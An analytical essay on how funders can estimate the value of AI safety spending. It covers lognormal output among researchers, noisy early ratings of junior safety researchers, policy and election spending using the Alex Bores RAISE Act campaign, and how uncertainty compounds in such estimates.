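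### Lognormal and power-law distributions

In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few cases account for a large share of the total. Income is heavy-tailed and height isn't.

A lognormal distribution arises when many independent factors multiply together. Suppose a researcher's output is the product of technical skill, judgment, effort and several other things. The logarithm of output is then a sum, and sums of many independent parts tend to follow a bell curve. The spread, s, is the standard deviation of that logarithm. At a spread of 1.5, someone one standard deviation above the median produces 4.5 times as much as the median researcher. In general:

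mean / median = exp(s² / 2)

share held by the top fraction = Φ(s − z)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, and z is the point that cuts off the top fraction (2.33 for the top 1%).

| Spread | Mean ÷ median | People below the mean | Held by top 10% | Held by top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 60% | 22% | 3% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 69% | 39% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 77% | 59% | 20% |
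| 2 | 7.4 | 84% | 76% | 37% |

So knowing that output is lognormal is of little use without knowing the spread. A commenter on Daniel and Todd's research review, *How much does performance differ between people?* (2021), warned that multiplying abilities together does not always produce stars. If output were the product of two abilities that each vary as much as IQ, the top 1% of people would produce only 1.6% of it. To get a spread of 1.5 from five independent abilities, each would have to vary so much that someone one standard deviation above the median was about twice as good at it as the median person.

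In a power law, the number of people above a given level falls by the same factor every time the level doubles. Alfred Lotka found a pattern of this kind in scientific publications in 1926. Under Lotka's law, the number of authors with n papers is proportional to 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, there are 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. The average number of papers per author then depends on the most prolific people. It is 3.2 if nobody writes more than 100 papers, and 4.6 if the limit is 1,000.

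*How much do people differ in productivity?* (80,000 Hours, 2021) says the two distributions are notoriously hard to tell apart, though the lognormal usually fits better. It suggests asking instead what share the top 1% or 10% hold, which is also closer to what a funder needs to know.

Alexander's survey asked about a typical graduate, and the answers came to $125,000. If respondents pictured the median graduate and the spread is 1.5, the average graduate is worth about $385,000. If they had already accounted for exceptional graduates, the average is $125,000.

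### Why one cohort says little about the next

Suppose a program trains 60 people at a time, and their later output follows the lognormal with a spread of 1.5. Even if the program never changed, the standard deviation of the cohort averages would be about 38% of the long-run average. At a spread of 2, it would be 95%. For a job in which individual output follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30% of the average, it would be 4%.

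Most of that variation comes from one or two people. At a spread of 2, the long-run average is 7.4 times the median researcher's output. In one in ten cohorts, the best fellow produces at least 343 times the median, which adds at least 5.7 times the median to the cohort's average. In another tenth of cohorts, the best fellow produces less than 35 times the median and adds less than 0.6 times the median. Most cohorts therefore fall below the long-run average, and a few far exceed it.

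To bring the error down to 10%, an evaluator would need about 850 people, or 14 cohorts, at a spread of 1.5. At a spread of 2, it would take about 5,400 people, or 89 cohorts, which would take a program running three cohorts a year about 30 years. A funder comparing two programs will learn more from how many fellows meet a fixed standard, such as holding a research job two years later. But that measure counts an outstanding researcher the same as an adequate one, so it misses much of the value.

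### How unequal output is in practice

*The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) counted the papers that 490,185 researchers published in the top five journals of their fields over nine and a half years. The top 1% of researchers wrote 10% of the papers, the top 5% wrote 26%, and two thirds of researchers were below the mean. In agriculture, a bell curve would predict about 35 researchers with ten or more papers, but there were 460.

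A lognormal distribution with a spread of 1 fits all the overall figures quite well. That is a lot of inequality, but the mean is still only 1.6 times the median.

O'Boyle and Aguinis concluded that performance follows a power law among researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. They fitted a bell curve and a power law to each of 198 samples, and the power law fitted better in 186 of them. For researchers, the average misfit score was 44 trillion for the bell curve and about 24,000 for the power law. But 24,000 is also a terrible score, so the comparison rules out the bell curve without showing that the power law is right.

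In *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, Joo, Aguinis and Bradley (2017) compared how well seven distributions fit 229 samples. In 75% of the samples, the best-fitting distribution had a tail that thins out faster than a power law's. They attribute this shape to some people steadily producing more than others, rather than to success compounding. In the exponential, the simplest distribution of this type, the top 1% account for just under 6% of the total.

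*On the Distribution of Job Performance* (Beck, Beatty and Sackett, 2014) raises a more basic objection, arguing that large departures from the bell curve are often an artifact of measurement. A fair measure should, among other things, cover the full range of performers and compare similar jobs over a fixed period. The bell curve fitted better when Beck and his colleagues used measures closer to this standard. The journal counts fall short of it because they leave out everyone who published nothing in those journals, but this omission makes output look more equal than it is. If as many researchers had published nothing as had published something, the top 1% of the combined group would account for about 15% of the papers.

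Daniel and Todd give this dispute little weight because they doubt the statistical methods behind the more specific claims. Their review of fields found that the top 1% account for 4% to over 80% of the total in heavy-tailed cases. The upper end comes from startups, where about 1% of the founders in one sample held 80% of the equity. In jobs such as cook or mail carrier, the top 1% produce 3% to 3.7%. The review made them slightly less confident that very heavy tails are widespread when performance has to be predicted in advance, but they still think such tails are common in complex work whose results can spread without limit. Alignment research is probably that kind of work, but nobody seems to have measured how much output varies between its researchers.

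### Ability, luck and position

A lottery has very unequal results, and no one should pay extra for last week's winner. To find out how much of science works this way, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, looked at where each scientist's most-cited paper falls in their career. It was equally likely to be the first, the last or any other paper. They then modeled the citations a paper receives in ten years as:

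impact = Q × p

Q is fixed for each scientist, and p is the luck of each paper, drawn from the same distribution for everyone. In their data, the variance on the logarithmic scale was 0.93 for luck and 0.21 for Q, so Q explains about 18% of the variation between single papers. A scientist one standard deviation above the median in Q gets 1.6 times the citations, and a paper one standard deviation luckier than the median gets 2.6 times.

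If Q alone determined output, the top 1% of scientists would hold about 3% of the total, similar to the share for mail carriers. Including differences in how many papers scientists write raises the figure to 7%. The rest of the inequality in citations is luck, which largely averages out over a long career but not over a short one. After two papers, a scientist's average (on the logarithmic scale) is 31% Q and 69% luck. Reversing those proportions takes ten papers, which a new researcher rarely has. The calculation also assumes that the papers have ten years of citations.

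These percentages come from established scientists. Newcomers may differ more from one another, since many of the weaker ones leave before they have a career to study. *Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) found the same random timing of the biggest hit in careers outside science, which makes the role of luck more believable.

Q may also measure something other than ability. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that the model works equally well if Q reflects a scientist's education or institution. Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, argues that success in science could even be completely random. Studies of how misprints spread through reference lists suggest that scientists copy about 80% of citations from other papers, so a paper that happens to get cited early keeps being cited.

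Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) ran a separate test on open-source software in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, measuring success by how many other packages come to depend on a person's code. They examined whether the success of a person's projects became less similar the further apart the projects were in that person's career. A permanent trait would keep even distant projects similar, while the effect of an earlier hit would fade. About a fifth of the similarity was permanent and the rest faded. They call the permanent part positional advantage because it mixes skill with visibility and standing on the platform. It didn't measurably change after ChatGPT's release, though the margin of error was wide.

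If Q is mostly ability, a training program should put its effort into selection. If Q is mostly position, a program may raise it by giving people a good mentor and introducing them to the right lab, and almost any competent applicant could benefit.

### What citations fail to measure

Citations are winner-takes-most, as several readers of Daniel and Todd's review pointed out, because researchers cite the best-known paper on a topic even if another is nearly as good. One reader asked whether a funder should pay 1,000 times more for a scientist who gets 1,000 more citations, when the runner-up's work may be almost as useful and the more-cited scientist may be building on it. If so, citations exaggerate differences in how useful researchers' work is.

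Citations can also understate them. A safety test that one AI company quietly adopts may reduce risk without being cited. A researcher who talks three colleagues out of a hopeless project earns no citations for it. Harmful work also counts as a success when measured by citations. A method for making models follow instructions could be cited thousands of times by people who use it to build more powerful products.

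Safety researchers disagree about which work is useful. A comment on *Evaluations of new AI safety researchers can be noisy* notes that many researchers consider most of some colleagues' work roughly useless, or even harmful. Two funders could therefore agree that output is heavy-tailed but name entirely different people as the top researchers.

### Spotting good researchers early

That post, Lawrence Chan's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023), seems to contain the only published ratings of junior safety researchers. An anonymous senior researcher listed 60 junior people they had first met before 2021 who already cared about AI safety when they met. The researcher guessed how promising each person had seemed at the time on a ten-point scale, then rated how promising each seemed now, often after looking them up online.

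The ratings rose by an average of 0.05 points, so the first impressions weren't biased in either direction. But the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points, which is large given that most of the ratings were between 5 and 8. The two people who now looked best had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The people with the highest first ratings mostly stayed promising or slipped a little, and usually looked likely to get a safety job but not to become top researchers.

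The accuracy of the first impressions depends on the spread of the ratings, which the senior researcher didn't give. If both sets of ratings had a standard deviation of 1 point, the correlation between them was 0.06, close to guessing. If it was 1.5 points, the correlation was a respectable 0.58. The researcher also reconstructed the first ratings from memory, and knowing how people turned out probably made the first impressions look more accurate than they were.

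Chan's post also collects stories of early failure. A workshop organizer told Chan in 2015 that he probably wasn't good enough at math to contribute to AI safety. Beth Barnes decided she was unsuited to technical research after a disastrous internship, and went on to lead the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit. These stories show that evaluators can be badly wrong, but not how often, because nobody collects stories from people who were rejected and would have failed.

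As a manager, Barnes found that even long work trials left her uncertain. She mostly wanted to know how fast someone would improve, and their performance depended a lot on how much attention she had given them. Applications reveal less, and first-round reviewers for Berkeley's AI doctoral program are expected to spend about ten minutes on each.

Research on ordinary hiring is slightly more encouraging. It finds that the best single method is structured interviews, which ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers the same way. Their correlation with later job performance is roughly 0.4. A recent reanalysis lowered the estimates for most methods by 0.1 to 0.2. In three MATS cohorts, application data had correlations of 0.28, 0.58 and 0.51 with mentors' ratings a few months later, calculated from the share of variation explained. Those ratings don't cover participants' later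 careers.

Some early signs predict success in science. Scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad predict later mathematical publications and awards, and past citations predict future ones. In business, a Canadian program rated inventions for a small fee, and 55% of the inventions it rated highest reached commercial success, compared with none of those it rated lowest. But this comparison only measures whether an invention succeeded at all, not whether the ratings could identify which of the good inventions would be worth a hundred times the others.

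### Picking a few people or funding many

Let r be the correlation between a selector's score and the logarithm of someone's later output. If both follow a bell curve, the predicted outputs are also lognormal, with a smaller spread:

predicted spread = r × s

With r = 0.4 and s = 1.5, the predicted spread is 0.6. The 1% of people who turn out to be most productive produce 20% of the output, but the 1% with the best scores will produce only about 4% of it, so funders can identify most of the top producers only afterwards.

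Whether this favors a few places or many depends on what the average applicant is worth. Suppose there are 100 applicants, a place costs $100,000, and the funder pays for everyone whose expected value exceeds that (all illustrative):

| Correlation | Places to fund if the average applicant is worth $200,000 | Net gain | Places to fund if the average applicant is worth $50,000 | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
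| 0 | 100 | $10.0M | 0 | $0 |
| 0.2 | 98 | $10.0M | 1 | under $0.1M |
| 0.4 | 80 | $10.5M | 7 | $0.3M |
| 0.6 | 63 | $11.5M | 11 | $0.8M |
| 1 | 39 | $13.9M | 11 | $1.9M |

If the average applicant is worth more than a place costs, a funder who can't predict applicants' value well should accept nearly everyone. Better prediction then lets the funder reject more people, but at realistic accuracy it adds only 5% to 15% to the total value. If the average applicant is worth less than a place costs, all of the gain comes from prediction, and a funder who can't predict shouldn't fund any places.

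Many programs have a fixed number of places instead. With ten places for the same 100 applicants, choosing by score rather than at random gives 2.5 times the output at a correlation of 0.4, and 3.5 times at 0.6. Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore adds as much output as filling 40% more places to the old standard. Programs could try to do this cheaply by having mentors score fellows on a common scale, then checking which parts of an application had predicted those scores. The recommendation to use a common scale comes from interviews with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, summarized in *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*.

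A selection process can also do worse than chance. If it reliably removes weak applicants but also removes unusual ones, it will fill the program with people close to the median. At a spread of 2, the mean is 7.4 times the median, so choosing applicants at random would be much better.

### Whether the best would have succeeded anyway

Defenders of training programs argue that a cohort's few stars justify training the rest, while critics argue that those stars would have reached the field anyway. Counting careers can't settle the disagreement, because it gives a star the same weight as everyone else.

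At a spread of 1.5, the top five people in a cohort of 60 produce about 55% of its output. Suppose each of them had a 5% chance of needing the program, and each of the other 55 had a 40% chance. The program would then have caused 37% of the careers but only 21% of the output. If the top five had a 40% chance and the others 20%, it would have caused 22% of the careers and 31% of the output. A survey that reports the percentage of participants who needed the program can therefore overstate or understate the share of output it caused.

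The same arithmetic shows how much credit for the top five a program needs to cover its costs. At $40,800 a place, 60 places cost $2.4 million. If the average participant's work is worth $125,000, the cohort produces $7.5 million, including $4.1 million from the top five. Suppose the program caused a fifth of what the other 55 produce. It then breaks even only if it also caused at least 43% of what the top five produce. If $125,000 is instead the value of the median participant, so that the average is $385,000, then 3% is enough. (The shares and the spread are illustrative.)

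Each side of the argument also assumes something about how well early ratings predict success. A star would have succeeded without the program only if someone else had recognized them and hired or funded them. If early ratings are as noisy as Chan's data suggest, other employers will overlook many future stars too, and a program that admits one by luck may make a large difference. But if stars are easy to spot, a program could admit only them, and the 55 others would have to justify their own places. Someone who had rated hundreds of applicants for programs like ML4Good's couldn't recall anyone admitted from the bottom tenth of the ratings who ended up in the top tenth. That suggests ratings predict success to some extent, although the two best people on the senior researcher's list came from the middle and below.

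Chan and Barnes kept going after several rejections, so perhaps determined people enter the field whatever any single program decides. But Chan has also met people who gave up on AI safety after one rejection from MATS or a similar program, and nobody knows how good they would have been.

Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, said the organization would not exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland, a founder of Timaeus, thought its research agenda would probably have appeared without MATS, but more than a year later. Founders may be generous to a program that helped them, and MATS chose which quotes to publish. Still, Hoogland's answer shows that a program can add value by speeding up work that would have happened anyway. If there is a 20% chance each year that human research stops mattering, a one-year head start for someone ten times as productive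 as the average researcher is worth two average careers.

A program could measure its effect on stars, most of whom are far from the admission cut-off, by following up the highly rated people it admitted who then couldn't come because of a visa refusal or a clash of dates. There won't be many, but a dozen such cases from several programs would be better evidence about the top of the distribution than anything published so far.

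## What policy funding buys

Policy funding is meant to change what AI developers are required to do, whereas training programs and research grants change how much safety research gets done. Funders can pursue policy change through research, persuasion or elections, and US tax law largely determines which of these a particular donor can pay for.

### From a grant to a rule

Policy money pays for staff, advertising or campaigning, which gets access to officials or wins votes. Access and votes change the probability that a rule passes. Developers then comply with the rule to some extent, and compliance lowers the risk:

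risk reduction = change in the chance of passing × share of the rule developers comply with × risk reduction under full compliance

Suppose, for illustration, that a $2 million campaign raises a safety-testing law's chance of passing from 10% to 13%. Suppose also that full compliance would lower risk by 2 basis points, and that developers would comply with 60% of the law. The campaign then lowers expected risk by 0.03 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.036 basis points, at a cost of about $56 million per basis point. The law will probably fail even with the campaign. If it passes, there is a 77% chance that it would have passed anyway.

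Policy research works out what a rule should require, such as which accidents a developer must report and to whom. It mostly affects how much good the rule does once it exists. Advocacy aims to raise the rule's chance of passing by persuading officials or the public to support it. Election spending aims to do the same by changing which lawmakers vote on it.

### What tax status allows

Most American charities are 501(c)(3) organizations, which means donors can deduct their gifts, but the charities can't support or oppose candidates and can lobby only within limits. Under the spending test that many of them choose, a charity with a $5 million budget can spend $400,000 a year on lobbying, and no charity can spend more than $1 million. Nonpartisan analysis doesn't count as lobbying, so a charity can do most policy research without using its lobbying allowance.

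A 501(c)(4) organization can lobby without limit and do some election work, as long as election work isn't its main activity. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate the spending with a candidate.

| | Tax deduction | Lobbying | Elections | Limit on a gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | yes | limited | none | none |
| 501(c)(4) organization | no | unlimited | some | none |
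| Super PAC | no | not its purpose | unlimited, without coordination | none |
| Candidate's campaign | no | not its purpose | direct | $3,500 per person per election |

Groups often combine these forms. Public First Action, the group Anthropic funds, is a 501(c)(4) tied to three super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

Tax rules make money for lobbying and elections scarcer than money for research. For a donor who saves 35% in tax, a $1,000 gift to a charity costs $650. A gift to a 501(c)(4), which isn't deductible, has to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to match it. Money already in a private foundation or donor-advised fund ordinarily can't pay for lobbying, and much of the Anthropic stock that donors have pledged may end up in such funds.

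Gifts to candidates are even scarcer because they have to come from individuals in small amounts. Eric Neyman, a researcher who writes about political donations, estimated in December 2025 that giving to one congressional campaign did about 25 times as much good per dollar as giving to a standard safety charity such as the Long-Term Future Fund. For donors who care only about preventing an AI takeover, Neyman lowered the figure to about 10.

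### The estimate for Alex Bores

Alex Bores is a New York state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the largest AI models to have a safety plan and report serious incidents. He announced a run for Congress in Manhattan on October 20, 2025. That day, Neyman (2025) urged readers to donate to the campaign and published the calculation behind the advice in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*.

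Neyman gave Bores a 20% chance of winning. The seat is safely Democratic, so the primary was the real contest, and extra votes would matter only if Bores was going to lose it narrowly:

| Step | Later in 2025 | Launch day |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 1,000 votes at $300 each | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Divided by a 1.6% chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 | $190,000 per point | $190,000 per point |
| Early money counts 2 or 2.5 times as much | $95,000 | $75,000 |
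| 10% less effective because opponents may respond | $105,000 | $85,000 |

A point here is one percentage point of the chance of winning. Early money counts for more because unions and politicians prefer to endorse candidates who look strong, and a good first-day total makes headlines. (At one stage the post's appendix gives $210,000 where it should have $190,000, but the final figures are right.)

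The 1.6% comes from a simple model of the vote. In its crudest version, the winner's margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 percentage points, Bores has a two-thirds chance of being in the top two of a close race, and he is as likely to finish just behind as just ahead. His chance of losing by less than a percentage point is then 1/30 × 2/3 × 1/2, or 1.1%. A more detailed simulation gave 1.45%. With 90,000 voters, 1,000 votes is slightly more than a percentage point, which raises the 1.45% to 1.6%.

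The estimate of $300 per vote has much less evidence behind it. Neyman usually assumes $100 per vote in a primary, but tripled that here because New York is expensive and the race would be well funded, and admitted, "I don't have a good source."

The second half of the estimate covers what a victory would be worth:

5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%, or 2 basis points

The 5% is how much the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the US government makes wise decisions about AI. Congress accounts for 10% of those decisions by importance, and Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI. The final factor of 2 covers what he might do outside Congress, for instance as a cabinet secretary.

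At $85,000 per point, 100 points would cost $8.5 million, or about $4.3 million per basis point. At $105,000 per point, the cost would be about $5.3 million per basis point. A reader of the post made this calculation and noted that the result was far below the $100 million per basis point that Zhang had been comfortable paying. Neyman stressed that $8.5 million wouldn't guarantee a win, since the price applies only to the next dollars the campaign receives.

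### How much the second half matters

The 2% is the most doubtful figure in the estimate. Congress has 535 voting members, so an average member has about 0.19% of its influence, and 2% is roughly eleven times that. Neyman chose the higher figure because Bores might be the only member who put AI safety first. That could well make Bores unusually influential on AI, but eleven times the average is a lot for a newcomer.

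The other problem is that the favorite in the race, Micah Lasher, might have done much of the same good. He had supported the RAISE Act. In *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026), Brad Carson, who runs the Public First super PAC backing Bores, said Lasher was also very good on AI: "We win either way." Suppose, for illustration, that Bores had three times an average member's influence and that Lasher would have done three quarters as much as Bores for AI safety. Electing Bores is then worth 0.14 basis points, and the price rises to between $61 million and $75 million per basis point. That is still below Zhang's $100 million, but no longer an extraordinary bargain.

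Neyman also compared a victory with other things $8.5 million could buy. Neyman guessed that having Bores in Congress would lead to an extra $50 million a year of federal money for technical safety research. Over a two-year term, that is about $12 of research funding for every dollar spent, though the government would probably choose grants less well than safety funders do. Neyman also guessed that the same $8.5 million could create about ten careers in AI governance, at $500,000 to $1 million each. Most of the earlier estimates for adding a technical researcher were well below that cost per career.

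Political donations are public, so they can also hurt a donor's chances of getting a federal job. Neyman thought a history of giving to Democrats had about a 10% chance of keeping a technical researcher from a federal job they would otherwise get, and a 20% chance for a governance researcher. Neyman still advised technical researchers to give, because most are unlikely to want such a job, but thought it was a close call for governance researchers.

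### A rebuild with wider ranges

Another forum writer rebuilt the first half of the model using ranges instead of single numbers for most inputs. The writer kept the structure and most of the central values, but gave only a 50% chance that a point costs between $36,000 and $380,000. Neyman's own range for launch day was $40,000 to $170,000. If a victory is worth 2 basis points, the wider range works out to $1.8 million to $19 million per basis point.

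The cost per vote affected the estimate most. Fifteen minutes of searching turned up a figure of $145 per vote from congressional elections in the 1990s, and a mailing experiment that implied an implausibly low cost. The person who did the rebuild thought the best way to improve the whole estimate would be to spend five to ten more hours on this input, which seems like little work for anyone planning to spend millions on an election.

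The price also rose as the race went on. By April 2026, the original author thought $3,500 would buy only about five votes, or $700 each, because so much money had come in. Each point now cost roughly $350,000, about four times as much as on launch day, although Bores's chance of winning had risen to 30%.

### What the primary showed

Bores lost on June 23 to Lasher, who won 39% of the vote (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Super PACs that favor safety rules, including ones tied to Public First Action, had spent $19 million supporting Bores. Leading the Future, a super PAC whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had spent $8 million against him. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to help Lasher, who then promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores.

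Bores's loss is very weak evidence about whether 20% was a good forecast, since that forecast gave him an 80% chance of losing. If a skeptic had said 5%, someone who initially found the two forecasts equally believable should now favor the skeptic's by only 54% to 46%. Results from 20 similar races would be far more informative, because a 20% chance in each implies about four wins, while a 5% chance implies about one. But Neyman expected opportunities this good only once every couple of years, so collecting 20 results would take decades.

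The election result is even weaker evidence of what a donation did, because nobody can observe how much the donation changed the probability of winning. A Bores victory wouldn't have proved that the money worked either.

Some of the inputs can be checked, though. The estimate assumed that if donations to Bores drew the industry's super PAC into the race, the super PAC would spend about $2 million. It spent four times that. At $300 per vote, the $19 million spent for Bores would have bought 63,000 votes in a race expected to have 90,000 voters, so the price of a vote must have risen steeply as spending grew. This doesn't contradict the original estimate, but a donor who applied it in June would have badly overestimated what a super PAC could still buy.

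An earlier loss supports the same conclusion. In 2022, effective altruist donors backed Carrick Flynn, who wanted to prevent pandemics, in a congressional primary in Oregon. *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn* discusses how much the $13 million spent could have shifted the odds, and one participant noted that political scientists are generally skeptical that donations do much. *Coming around to political donations*, written by a donor, concludes that Flynn lost "not for lack of funding" and that it is better to back people who have already won local office. Bores had already won local office, but he also lost.

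### When opponents respond

A donation loses value if it provokes spending by the other side:

net value of a dollar = 1 − (opposing dollars it provokes × their effectiveness relative to the donor's dollar)

Neyman assumed that an extra $1 million raised on launch day would lead opponents to spend about $340,000 more in expectation. Because super PAC ads are perhaps a quarter as effective as early gifts to a campaign, this spending would cancel 8.5% of the donation's value, which Neyman rounded up to 10%. The person who rebuilt the model thought 10% was too low but had no evidence for a better number.

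The discount should be much larger for super PACs, since their opponents buy the same kind of ads. If opponents respond to each dollar with 80 cents of equally effective spending (an illustrative figure), only a fifth of its value remains.

The opposition might not exist without safety advocacy. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that investors set up the super PAC Leading the Future, with more than $100 million, in response to Anthropic's push for AI laws. If so, the cost of that push includes the money safety groups have to spend to outspend the super PAC in later races. Kovacevich also thought both sides were mainly trying to show other politicians what happens to people who propose AI rules.

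It isn't clear what message Bores's defeat sent. Leading the Future could claim it as a warning, but the group's attacks also brought him national attention and made AI a leading issue in his campaign. The Information called the result a Pyrrhic victory for the group because it had turned a quiet primary into national news and voters may now think more about AI.

Counts of wins and losses don't show what would have happened without the super PACs' money. CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries. But *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported that in November, the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones. Super PACs often back incumbents and other likely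 winners, which inflates the first count, and they spend most heavily on close races, which makes the second look worse.

### Whether lobbying changes policy

Research on ordinary lobbying suggests that it buys access fairly reliably but policy much less reliably. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment run with a group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet with its members. All of these members had donated to campaigns, but the group told only a random selection of the offices that they were donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often in the offices that were told.

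Evidence on whether advocacy changes legislators' votes is mixed. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Bergan and Cole randomly chose which Michigan legislators would get calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill, and the calls raised support by about 12 percentage points. But *The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reports no effect from professional lobbying in four experiments in two state legislatures. State legislators may also be easier to persuade on bullying than on a bill that large companies are paying to stop.

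Federal policy usually doesn't change, even when groups lobby for it. Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 randomly chosen issues for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), and after four years policy had not changed on about six in ten. The amount of money each side had did not reliably predict who won. The tendency for policy to stay the same favors people who prefer the current rules, who at the moment are mostly those who want fewer rules on AI.

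Policy spending can be worth paying for even if it only slightly changes the odds that a bill passes. Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) modeled lobbying on energy bills in one Congress and estimated that the spending had very little effect on a bill's chance of passing. Yet the average return to the companies was over 130%, because the bills were worth so much to them. Safety advocates make the same argument about existential risk, but a safety funder has to guess the value of a rule, whereas an energy company can look up what a tax credit is worth.

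Advertising seems to sway voters most in primaries. Kalla and Broockman pooled 49 field experiments in 2018, and their best estimate of the persuasive effect of campaign contact and ads in general elections was zero, though they found effects in primaries. Neyman guessed that a vote costs $2,500 in a close general election and usually $100 in a primary.

### Who gets credit for the RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Several people and groups could claim some credit for it. Bores sponsored it and, by Neyman's account, spent a great deal of political capital persuading the legislature's leaders to allow a vote. Those leaders and the governor could each have blocked it. Lasher and many other legislators supported it. Researchers had worked out what a safety plan should contain, and some developers had published plans voluntarily.

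Brown and colleagues report that Leading the Future opposed Bores's original bill but accepted an amended one. So an advocate who helped pass the bill can claim credit only for the weaker version. An opponent who weakened it might also have made its passage possible, in which case both sides contributed to the law.

The effect of New York's law is also uncertain. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, so part of what New York requires would happen anyway. President Trump has proposed a federal framework that would bar states from making their own AI rules, which would nullify New York's law.

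Suppose the New York act would lower risk by 1 basis point if it were the only such law, but California's law already achieves 80% of that. If the New York law has a 70% chance of surviving, its expected additional effect is 0.14 basis points. A group that spent $500,000 to raise the chance of passing by 10 percentage points would then have bought 0.014 basis points, at about $36 million per basis point. If the group claimed the whole basis point in its annual report, the cost would appear to be $500,000 per basis point, about 70 times lower. All these numbers are illustrative, and nobody can observe how much the group changed the chance of passing.

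A funder can at least ask a policy group for evidence about the group's own work, such as whether its wording appeared in the bill, who asked for that wording and when, and whether anyone else proposed the same text. This evidence won't measure a change in risk, but it can show that the group had nothing to do with a law it claims credit for.

### Is advocacy neglected?

Neyman thought donating to Bores compared very favorably with every technical option, partly because billionaires already fund the best technical research. Tax law strengthens this argument by making it hard to move most of that money into lobbying or elections. Rules also apply to developers that would ignore a published safety method. A tiny shift in congressional spending could exceed all private giving to AI safety.

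Headcounts are weaker evidence that policy work is neglected, since policy and other non-technical safety work employ nearly as many people as technical work. Lobbying is neglected, because many of these people don't do it, but that doesn't make policy work in general neglected. The grantmakers in Alexander's survey valued a typical policy person slightly less than a new technical graduate, though their answers on policy were hard to interpret.

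Critics can also point out that policy goals are often vague. A researcher trying to stop a model from flattering users can test whether a method works, but a group that wants "better AI policy" can count almost any meeting as progress. Safety advocates also disagree about the goal, since some want a pause in AI development and others want companies to report accidents. Bores once argued that America can win the AI race only if AI is safe. One of Neyman's readers worried that electing someone with that view could make moderate rules more likely but strong ones less likely.

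A rule can also do harm, for instance by requiring a useless test that gives everyone false confidence. If 30% of the rules a group promotes do as much harm as the others do good (again an illustrative figure), its work is worth only 40% as much as if every rule helped. Public anger about AI may make politicians readier to regulate it. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centers with helping to shape key races. But politicians could satisfy many of these voters by restricting where companies build data centers, which does little about dangerous models.

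The other objection is that good rules depend on technical results. A law that requires developers to test for deception achieves little without a working test. Suppose the law has a 10% chance of passing and a working test has a 20% chance of existing in time, so the chance of getting both is 2%. Raising the law's chance by 5 percentage points adds 1 point to that, while raising the test's chance by 5 points adds half a point, so advocacy that achieves the first is worth twice as much as research that achieves the second. Once the law has passed, the same research adds the full 5 points, and more lobbying for the law adds nothing.

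## When the model itself is uncertain

The comparison between lobbying for a testing law and paying for the test can go wrong in several ways. The funder may use the wrong numbers, such as a 10% chance that the law passes when the true chance is 3%. Its model may leave something out or combine the numbers incorrectly. The work may also do harm, in which case a bigger grant does more damage. Health economists have good tools for dealing with wrong numbers but much weaker ones for dealing with wrong models.

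Parameter uncertainty is doubt about a model's inputs, and structural uncertainty is doubt about its form. *Critical assessment of uncertainty in economic evaluations on influenza vaccines* traces structural uncertainty to the choice of model and the way its parts connect. That choice greatly changes the earlier estimate of what one more researcher adds, which was 0.009 basis points if AI replaces human researchers, 0.097 if it makes them all more productive, and 0.48 if it leaves human judgment as the bottleneck. The largest estimate is more than 50 times the smallest, even though all three cases use the same curve and the same 10% chance of success. Measuring the 10% more precisely wouldn't help a funder choose between the three cases.

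### How errors multiply

The illustrative $1 million training grant from the start can be written as five factors:

5 researchers × 5 years × 0.4 results a year × 1/20 adopted × 0.1 basis points = 0.05 basis points

Suppose the funder is 90% sure that each factor is within three times of the truth, in either direction. If all five were three times too high, the answer would be 3⁵ = 243 times too high. But independent errors partly cancel. Measured in powers of ten, they combine as:

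total error = √(error₁² + error₂² + error₃² + error₄² + error₅²)

A factor of three is 0.48 powers of ten, so the total is √5 × 0.48 = 1.07 powers of ten, or a factor of about 12. The 90% range for the grant then runs from 0.004 to 0.58 basis points, still a spread of about 140-fold, even though the uncertainty in each input looked tolerable.

The errors may not be independent, though. A grantmaker who likes a program will tend to be optimistic about every input, which puts the true range much closer to the extreme case.

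One very uncertain input can add more error than all the others combined. If the funder knows the effect of an adopted result only to within a factor of 30, the total error is a factor of 57. Learning the other four inputs exactly would reduce that only to a factor of 30.

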